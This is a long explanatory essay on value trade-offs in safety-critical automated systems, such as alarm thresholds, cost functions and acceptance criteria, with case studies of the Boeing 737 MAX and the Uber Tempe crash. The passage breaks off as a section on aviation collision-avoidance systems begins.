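# Who Should Make Value Trade-offs in Safety-Critical AI, and How the Decisions Are Recorded and Reviewed

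## Where does designing a safety-critical AI system require a value judgement?

A safety-critical system is a machine or software whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include aircraft controls, hospital alarms and self-driving car software. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence, usually machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large numbers of past examples. Others, such as the scores that rank patients for a donor organ, use formulas that people wrote. Both kinds of system act on incomplete information, so both will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to decide in advance which mistakes the system should make more often.

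A value trade-off is a design choice that accepts more of one harm or drawback to reduce another, and that data alone cannot settle. For example, a more sensitive household smoke detector may wake the family over burnt toast, while a less sensitive one misses some slow fires. Testing can measure the false alarms and missed fires at each setting, but it cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to detect one more fire.

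Trade-offs of this sort enter the design of an AI system in four places. The decision threshold is the score or probability above which the system acts. The cost function gives each outcome a penalty, so that the system can choose the action with the lowest expected total. The acceptance criterion is the highest level of risk at which the system may go into use. The designers, or somebody above them, also limit where the system may operate. Each of these choices is usually written as a number or a line in a specification, so it is easy to mistake for a purely technical setting.

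### The decision threshold

A machine-learning hospital alarm typically produces a probability, such as a 12% chance that a patient has a given disease. Whether 12% is high enough to call a nurse urgently is a separate question.

The standard way to set the alarm threshold is to compare the expected losses from sounding the alarm and staying silent. Let p be the probability of disease, C_FP the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a missed case. Sounding the alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying silent is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × C_FN. Sounding the alarm therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is 1/20, or 0.05, if a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, and 1/5, or 0.20, if a miss counts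 4 times as much.

In this invented example, a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, and is choosing between those two thresholds. The last two columns give the total harm, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Threshold | Ill patients caught | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss counts 19 | Total cost if a miss counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 140 | 60 | 360 | 1,500 | 600 |
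| 0.05 | 180 | 20 | 760 | 1,140 | 840 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 catches 40 more patients and adds 400 false alarms, or 10 false alarms for each extra case caught. Someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should choose 0.05, while someone who thinks it is 4 times as bad should stay at 0.20. The two may recommend different thresholds even if they agree on every figure about the patients. A bigger trial would estimate the 40 and the 400 more precisely, and a better model might reduce the false alarms per extra case from 10 to 6, but they would still disagree because 6 is between 4 and 19.

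Doctors can also use the formula in reverse, to work out the value judgement that a treatment threshold implies. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, point out that anyone who treats patients once their risk of disease reaches 5% is in effect judging a missed case to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A default threshold of 0.50 likewise amounts to a judgement that the two errors are equally bad.

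The weighting of missed cases against false alarms can enter even earlier, through the choice of accuracy measure. Assel and colleagues imagined a disease that is fatal if missed and easy to cure if caught, in a population where 20% have it. One test catches 95% of the ill but clears only half of the healthy. The other catches only half of the ill but clears 95% of the healthy. A common accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The first test gets 0.41 and the second 0.14. The second test scores better, despite missing half of the ill, because the Brier score of a yes-or-no test is its error rate, and most people in the population are healthy. Assel and colleagues prefer net benefit, which counts the cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the odds that the threshold implies. At a 5% threshold, the first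 test scores higher, 0.169 to 0.098. At a 20% threshold, the two tests tie. A team that picks "the more accurate model" may therefore have made the trade-off without noticing.

*Decision curve analysis revisited*, a statistical paper that derives the same threshold, describes the ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. The allocation of donor kidneys is an example. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 never reached a patient, often because the organ deteriorated while coordinators offered it down the waiting list in the required order. Coordinators can leave the order to place a difficult kidney faster, but this passes over people higher on the list. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system to recommend when to do so. It estimates the probability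 that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The penalty is 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the required order and β for needlessly taking an easy one out of it, so the system recommends keeping to the order when the probability is at least 1/(1 + β).

The researchers set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds and means that saving an organ counts twice as much as keeping to the order. With this setting, their most accurate model identified 66.7% of the better-quality hard-to-place kidneys in past data and needlessly diverted 13.7% of the easy-to-place ones. The researchers also plotted results for other values of β and suggest that studies of clinicians and coordinators could inform the choice, but nobody on the waiting list chose the value they used.

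### The cost function

A single threshold is enough for a yes-or-no alarm, but a self-driving car needs a list of penalties because it has to choose between many possible movements several times a second, each with a range of possible outcomes.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces a list of bad outcomes and their magnitudes from a patent awarded to Google. In the patent's example, an automated car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it must decide whether to move into the left lane to see better. The list assigns a magnitude of 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 to colliding with an oncoming vehicle, 5,000 to colliding with the truck, 50 to interfering with a planned right turn, and 10 to losing the camera's current view. The car multiplies each magnitude by the outcome's probability, so a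 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian adds 1 point, the same as a 10% chance of losing the camera view. Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples and may never have been used in a car. Still, any list of this kind sets exchange rates between outcomes, and in this one hitting a pedestrian is as bad as interfering with 2,000 right turns. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems use similar weights to trade off mid-air collisions against needless alerts.

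Public discussion of automated cars has mostly concerned crash dilemmas, such as one in which a child runs out in front of a tunnel and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Goodall objects that these dilemmas offer two options with certain outcomes, whereas real driving involves small probabilities, and that critics can dismiss the whole subject because such dilemmas are rare. Routine decisions, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian or when to turn left across oncoming traffic, are harder to dismiss.

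Choosing a car's position within its lane also requires a value judgement, as Goodall shows with an example from another patent. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise total expected harm, it should move slightly towards the small car, because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them agreed to this shift in risk. *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018), an essay from the US think tank New America, treats staying in the centre of the lane, moving away from the truck and moving away from the more vulnerable small car as equally defensible. It objects mainly that developers tend to leave the judgement unstated.

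The lane case also requires a decision about whose risk to count, which a list of penalties can conceal. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios with a planner that could count the car's own risk, everyone else's risk, or the average of the two. Compared with counting only the car's risk, using the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Counting only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put so much on the car.

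These results come from simulations in which the researchers set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car's next move, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets. The finding that the choice of perspective changes how the car drives seems more likely to hold. The "average" is also a value trade-off, because it gives the car half the weight and everybody around it the other half, and a designer could have picked a different split. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) notes that manufacturers have an incentive to favour the car's own passengers, which gives them a commercial reason to pick a different split.

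### The acceptance criterion and the value of a statistical life

Even after the thresholds and penalties are set and engineers have measured how often the system fails, deciding whether it is safe enough to switch on requires a value judgement.

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) asks how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists needed it to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they settled for that probability and not a higher one, and whether anyone had consciously posed the problem in this form. Regulators sometimes set such a number explicitly. According to Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), US agencies have set the limit for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA at a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Toxicologists can estimate which dose produces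 that risk, but choosing that limit over 1 in 100,000 requires a value judgement. For a self-driving car, the equivalent question is whether it must match the average human driver, match a sober and attentive one, or do better than both.

Setting a single price on risk reduction and applying it everywhere can make such decisions less arbitrary. The value of a statistical life is the total that people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from rising prices and real incomes, as the method has stayed the same since 2013. For example, if 100,000 people each faced a 1-in-100,000 chance of death and would each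 pay $142 to eliminate it, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

An analyst can then compare safety measures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better sensor would add $500 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars, or $50 million in all. If it prevents four deaths, it costs $12.5 million per death prevented and passes. If it prevents three, it costs about $16.7 million per death prevented and fails, at least if only deaths are counted.

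The figure applies only to anonymous, anticipated deaths. Goodall notes that it doesn't entitle anyone to pay the money and then kill a person, and that hardly anyone consults it when miners are trapped underground. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain, which would matter for a car in the last second before a crash. The figure also doesn't account for who bears the risk and who benefits from it. Using the same value for everybody is a choice too, and agencies have revisited it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at double the adult rate, and dropped it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, a summary of the official notice.

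### Limits on where the system may operate

A company can make a self-driving car safer without improving the car, by keeping it off icy roads. But then people who need a ride in winter go without one or drive themselves. Whoever decides where a system may operate is weighing the harm it might do outside those limits against the good it might do there.

The kidney study offers a documented example from medicine. Pollack and colleagues let their system act only when it had enough evidence. Each of two simple models gives a range for the probability of early acceptance, a 99% confidence interval, and a model recommends an action only if the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. If both models abstain, or if they contradict each other, the kidney goes to individual review. Out of 21,574 test kidneys the system settled 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. (In the study a more complex model stood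 in for the human reviewers.)

This rule is partly a neutral way to handle uncertainty, but the 99% level is a choice. A stricter level would send more cases for human review, which takes time while the kidney deteriorates, and a laxer one would let more doubtful recommendations through. What counts as too uncertain to act also depends on the weight β, which reflects how bad one thinks each error is. For one group of donor kidneys, the only model with a usable estimate put the probability between 0.486 and 0.710. That range contains the threshold of two thirds, so the system deferred. Had the researchers set β at 0.25, counting a saved organ four times as much as the order of the queue, the threshold would have been 0.80, and the system would have sent the same kidneys out of sequence without human review, on the same evidence.

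### Could designers just report the probabilities?

An engineer might object that the technical job is to get the probabilities right, and that someone else can decide what to do about them. Philosophers of science debated this division of work in the 1950s, and their debate applies well to AI systems.

Rudner's argument is now known as the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we can be much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as scientists, because accepting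 hypotheses is part of their job.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is not part of a scientist's job. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but too weak for the children, in which case any single verdict would be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide.

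Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that to report a probability of p is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered the objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his own view. The dispute is hard to settle at this level of abstraction.

Douglas's argument is more concrete, and probably more damaging to Jeffrey. Scientists make judgement calls long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have examined the same slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, seven experts could not agree, so they took a majority vote. Calling the borderline slides cancerous pushes regulators towards rules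 that may be needlessly expensive, while calling them harmless pushes regulators towards rules that may not protect the public enough. Blinding the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because other liver damage showed which rats had received the high doses. Any probability reported later already depends on these calls. Douglas thinks values help decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a result to be true is still no evidence for it.

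Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the same holds for machine learning, and that the problem starts during training. When the two errors differ in importance, developers often give the training procedure a table of penalties for errors, and the program adjusts itself to minimise the total. Different penalties produce different models from the same data, so the values are built into the model before anyone uses it. Karaca does concede to Jeffrey that measuring how well a finished model fits a chosen set of test data involves no social values.

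Karaca's point is right about the models he describes, but the kidney system suggests that some designs can avoid the problem. Pollack and colleagues first estimated the probabilities and introduced β only afterwards, so a hospital or a regulator could replace 0.5 with another number without retraining anything. That is close to Jeffrey's division of labour, though the separation isn't complete, because somebody still decided to predict "accepted within 100 offers" rather than, say, whether the transplant would succeed. But the largest value judgement is in one visible place, where somebody other than the programmer can change it.

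Some systems have to act on their estimates without a person deciding what to do. A hospital screen can display 12% and leave the decision to a doctor, but a car that estimates a 12% chance that a pedestrian will step off the kerb has to respond by itself. Jeffrey describes a skater who is fairly confident that the ice will hold. A gambler can adjust the size of a bet to match a degree of confidence, but the skater cannot arrange to fall in "only part way". Unlike the skater, the car can respond partially by slowing down a little, but choosing how much to slow down again means weighing delay against injury, and that choice has to be in the software before the journey begins.

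So for autonomous systems, Jeffrey's reply still requires a value judgement, but a different person makes it, and earlier. Jeffrey never claimed to remove the judgement, since the doctor and the vet still had to weigh the consequences. His worry about one verdict for many users becomes more serious, because the same driving software affects passengers, cyclists and the driver of the small car in the next lane, who cannot each apply their own weights as the doctor and the vet could.

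### Four tests for whoever decides

If somebody has to choose the weights, it could be engineers, committees, regulators or the public. Four tests cover most of what matters in deciding among them.

Consistency means that the decider treats like cases alike across products, places and times. If two hospitals buy the invented alarm and one sets the threshold at 0.05 and the other at 0.20, a patient with a 10% risk will set off the alarm only in the first. That may be fine if false alarms do more harm in the second hospital, for instance because it has fewer nurses, but not if the only difference is who installed the software.

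Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the decision, and that others can make them change it. Accountability is harder to establish for software than for a human driver because, as Goodall observes, the software may have been programmed years before the crash. It is also doubtful when modellers choose the error costs on behalf of a bank or a hospital, as in Karaca's account, because the modeller who chose the costs and the institution that used them can each blame the other.

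Transparency means that the people affected can find out what the decider chose and why. Explicit penalties make this easier. Goodall notes that after a crash, investigators could ask for the car's calculations and trace how it reached its decision, which is much harder with a model that learned its behaviour from examples. Publishing the penalties without the reasons for them would show what the decider chose but not why.

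A decision is legitimate if the decider has the right to impose it on people who disagree. A company that puts one carefully reasoned formula into every car it sells, publishes it in full and names the executive responsible might still lack that right. Its customers chose to buy the car, but the formula also affects people who made no such choice, such as the driver of the small car in the right-hand lane.

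## What happens when engineers decide?

Engineers set most thresholds and penalties by default, because the software will not run until somebody has entered a number. There are also good reasons to leave the choice to them. They know how the system works and where it fails, and they notice trade-offs that others, such as a committee of ethicists, would be unlikely to think of. For example, *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) reports that Philip Koopman's team at Carnegie Mellon University found that a commonly used computer vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests, even through long stretches of video in which a human viewer could plainly see them.

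Engineers can also act quickly. A programmer who finds such a fault can often start fixing it the same day, while a regulator may need years to change a rule. Engineers also have professional codes, such as that of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which requires members to put public safety first and to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if somebody overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life. Many engineers in industry, and most programmers, work without a licence, so the code barely binds them, but it describes what the public expects.

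This case for letting engineers decide assumes that they actually make the choice and that their knowledge reaches the people who need it. Two well-documented accidents give reason to doubt both assumptions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did not use machine learning, but its designers, like those of a hospital alarm, had to decide when a system should act on evidence that may be wrong.

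Most of what follows comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. It reads as a case against Boeing, which disputes parts of it, but it quotes the company's own emails at length.

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put bigger engines on the existing 737. The new engines did not fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust could now tip the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control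 column slacken, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a smooth response. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, and when these didn't solve the problem, it turned to software.

The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle of attack. MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not check a bad reading against the other. When the reading was too high and certain other conditions held, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots, and could do it repeatedly.

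On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat saved it by telling the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain's log entry for the earlier flight listed the warnings but left out the remedy.

Relying on one sensor was a value trade-off. Had MCAS compared the two sensors and switched itself off whenever they disagreed, it would have pushed the nose down by mistake less often, but it would also sometimes have been off when the aircraft really was close to a stall. Smoke detectors involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed fires.

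The danger of a false MCAS activation depended on how fast the pilots reacted. Regulators grade failures by their worst effect, from minor to catastrophic, and require stronger safeguards for the worse grades. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten, and called the result "catastrophic". According to Boeing's hazard assessment, a pilot who took that long could no longer stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The same malfunction could therefore count as manageable or catastrophic, depending on how quickly the assessors assumed a pilot would react. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as a safety-critical system, which would have brought closer scrutiny. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, acknowledged after the crashes that they should have.

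One slow simulator run doesn't show that pilots in general are slow. But by Rudner's argument, how much evidence one needs before accepting that pilots will cope depends on how serious it would be if they didn't. And a test pilot was, if anything, better prepared than an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS.

Boeing then changed the design of MCAS, which weakened the evidence that it was safe. In March 2016 the company gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. Hours after the programme's leaders approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

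The FAA leaves much of its checking to representatives, who are Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf (Congress has since tightened this arrangement). At least four of them knew about the ten-second result, which appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that any representative told the FAA. In 2013, a representative also approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". In 2017, when Boeing discovered that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet, a representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

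Boeing replied in a September 2020 letter that its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times, by name, and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators or from some airlines, that MCAS is technically part of speed trim, and that no rule required the company to pass on the simulator result. But it accuses Boeing of concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots and withholding crucial information from the FAA. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the shorter manual by saying that pilots should not get more information than is useful to them. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations.

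They may be right about that, which is not reassuring. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also quotes a joint review by aviation authorities, which found that information about MCAS reached disconnected groups within the FAA in fragments. The review also found that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned key details of how MCAS worked from the certification documents. These findings explain more than the committee's charge of concealment does, because they hold whether or not anyone intended to conceal information.

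The FAA also made a trade-off after the first crash. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, it estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. The agency may have thought the risk over a few months tolerable, since the estimate covered the fleet's whole lifetime.

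### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

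| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the way; the car plans to steer around it |
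| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the way; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

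Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it held off for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that wasn't there and would have braked violently.

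That concern was reasonable. Cars that brake hard without cause can get hit from behind. Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not link these to false braking. Real emergencies are also rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so even a small rate of false alarms could have produced many more false emergencies than real ones.

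But the delay was a value trade-off, like the hospital's alarm threshold. Uber accepted more harm to people in front of the car in exchange for fewer needless stops. For one second, no probability of a collision was high enough to trigger hard braking. At 43 mph, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. Uber could not have determined by testing whether fewer needless stops were worth travelling that distance without hard braking.

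After the one-second delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. This rule gave almost no weight to the difference between hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph, as the car did, and hitting her at 20 mph.

The delay was probably less harmful than Uber's limit on how abruptly the braking force could build up. When the emergency began, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits and with brakes that responded perfectly, a rough calculation puts the impact at 30 to 35 mph, which is not much better. After the crash, Uber quadrupled the limit on braking build-up, and with the new value the same calculation gives 20 to 25 mph. A setting that seems to be about smoothness therefore had a large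 effect on how hard the car would hit somebody.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo sells the system and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and both systems ran together, so the conflict could have been solved earlier with more engineering time.

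All this left the human operator as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The software had given her no alert when the delay began. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber had reason to know this, as it had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. Yet a few months before the crash, it cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

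Nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions. Its self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety on top of his other duties, though he had no background in it. Removing any one safeguard might have been tolerable while the others were in place, but somebody working on a safety plan would have noticed that Uber was removing the others too. Uber responded to the findings by expressing regret and promising to "further prioritize safety", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

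### Did the engineers really decide?

At Boeing, a sales contract had settled one of the most important trade-offs before engineers designed the MCAS flight-control software. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut at least $1 million from the price of every 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised all its options. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the House transportation committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

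From then on, engineers chose only among designs that would not trigger the training. In 2013 one of them proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes an estimate of speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing already fitted it to the 787. Management rejected the proposal because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. That year, the employees who discussed what to call MCAS wrote that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from one part of its electronics testing to save money.

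The evidence of commercial pressure at Uber is weaker. The company described the move to a single operator as an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road, but the braking delay looks like an ordinary engineering choice.

In his contribution to the discussion by Koopman and colleagues, Koopman argues that managing financial risk and assessing safety are related but different. Even if nobody intends harm, a company that manages only its financial risk will leave a hazard alone if the fix costs more than the lawsuits it expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix costs $40 million and would prevent four deaths, and that the company expects to settle each death for $5 million. Leaving the hazard alone saves it $20 million. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the same fix is worth $56.8 million, so it should go ahead. Koopman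 adds that companies tend to underestimate how often the bad outcome will happen, which makes the fix look even less worthwhile to them.

Engineers share the blame with managers, because they made some bad decisions of their own within the limits others had set. Boeing's engineers did not repeat the failure analysis in 2016, and the contract that explains why Boeing wanted no simulator training doesn't explain that omission. Uber's engineers built software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her.

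### What became of the engineers' objections

Several people at Boeing saw the danger. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative again raised the problem of faulty sensor readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, but that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. Something close to this happened on both flights.

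Most of the people who dismissed these concerns were other Boeing technical staff, particularly the test pilots. The story of greedy managers overruling honest engineers therefore fits the airspeed indicator, but not the most important warnings about MCAS. Those warnings failed because other experts weighed the same system's risks differently, and there was no procedure for settling the disagreement or telling anyone outside about it.

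The representatives' position made this worse. Under a professional code, an engineer whose warning goes unheeded should take it to an outside authority. Boeing's representatives were already supposed to act for that authority, but Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

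Managers at the regulator, the FAA, also overruled their engineers. At least 13 of the FAA's technical experts, along with four managers and a pilot, recommended against accepting Boeing's proposal for protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cable from fragments of a broken engine, but FAA management accepted it. In February 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected a plan to remove lightning protection from the wings of the 787. Boeing appealed, and a week later the FAA's managers reversed the decision. Managers have the right to overrule their experts, and sometimes they should, because experts on one component may give it too much weight. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no persuasive rebuttal of the experts' concerns about the rudder cable.

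These cases show that an engineer can see a problem, put it in writing and send it to colleagues without anything changing. They can't show how often companies ignore their engineers, because the committee was looking for missed warnings. A warning that Boeing had acted on would have prevented an accident, and there would have been no investigation.

### Many hands and no one responsible

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named a difficulty he saw in government the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result, even if it is clearly wrong. Each person did only a part, and each part may look excusable.

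MCAS fits this description well, because the people with the authority to act lacked information held by others who did not have that authority. Teal approved the 2016 redesign. He told the committee that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers but supervised none of them: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". The representatives who knew about the ten-second result had no duty to report it. The FAA officials approved the shorter manual without knowing what they were leaving out.

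The people who contributed to the Uber crash included whoever set the delay, whoever switched off Volvo's automatic braking and whoever removed the second operator. The NTSB attributes these choices to Uber's self-driving division as a whole and does not assign legal blame. The operator is the easiest to hold responsible because she was in the car, but she chose none of the settings that made her attention so important.

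Leaving value trade-offs to engineers therefore provides poor accountability, at least in large organisations. Accountability might be better in a small team where one person understands the whole system and takes formal responsibility for it, though such teams build few of the systems that can kill people.

Leaving these decisions to engineers can also make them inconsistent, which is easier to overlook. The risk Uber's test car posed to pedestrians such as Herzberg depended on which company's engineers had written the active software. When a human was driving, Volvo's system would brake to make a collision less severe, but when Uber's software was in control, the car would not. Every Boeing airliner except the 737 MAX has a central display that shows pilots which systems have failed and helps them deal with the most urgent warning first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one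 to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Some variation of this kind is sensible because old and new designs have different costs, but nobody had to explain to passengers why the display was too expensive for the MAX and not for Boeing's other airliners.

Boeing's engineers wrote down a surprising amount, but pilots and passengers could see none of it. The ten-second simulator result was in the company's files for six years before the first crash, along with the worries about the sensor and the reasons for calling MCAS an addition to speed trim. The result became public at a committee hearing in October 2019, a year after the Lion Air crash, and newspapers covered it widely. Five weeks later, the committee's staff asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, about it, and he seemed not to have heard of it.

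## How did aviation committees balance collisions against false alarms?

Boeing's engineers weighed false alarms against missed stalls within a single company. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions settled a similar trade-off in committees for the system that warns airline pilots of an imminent mid-air collision. The newest version is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), about which the designers have published an unusual amount. The airliner version reads its advice from a table that does not change in flight. A computer calculated the table from penalties that people chose, so people had to decide how many needless alarms to accept for each collision avoided.

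### Rules whose reasons had been lost

US authorities began work on a last-resort warning system after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Two more collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, led them to require it on large aircraft. The system, called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), gives pilots two kinds of warning. A traffic alert points out a nearby aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and it takes priority over the air traffic controller's instructions.

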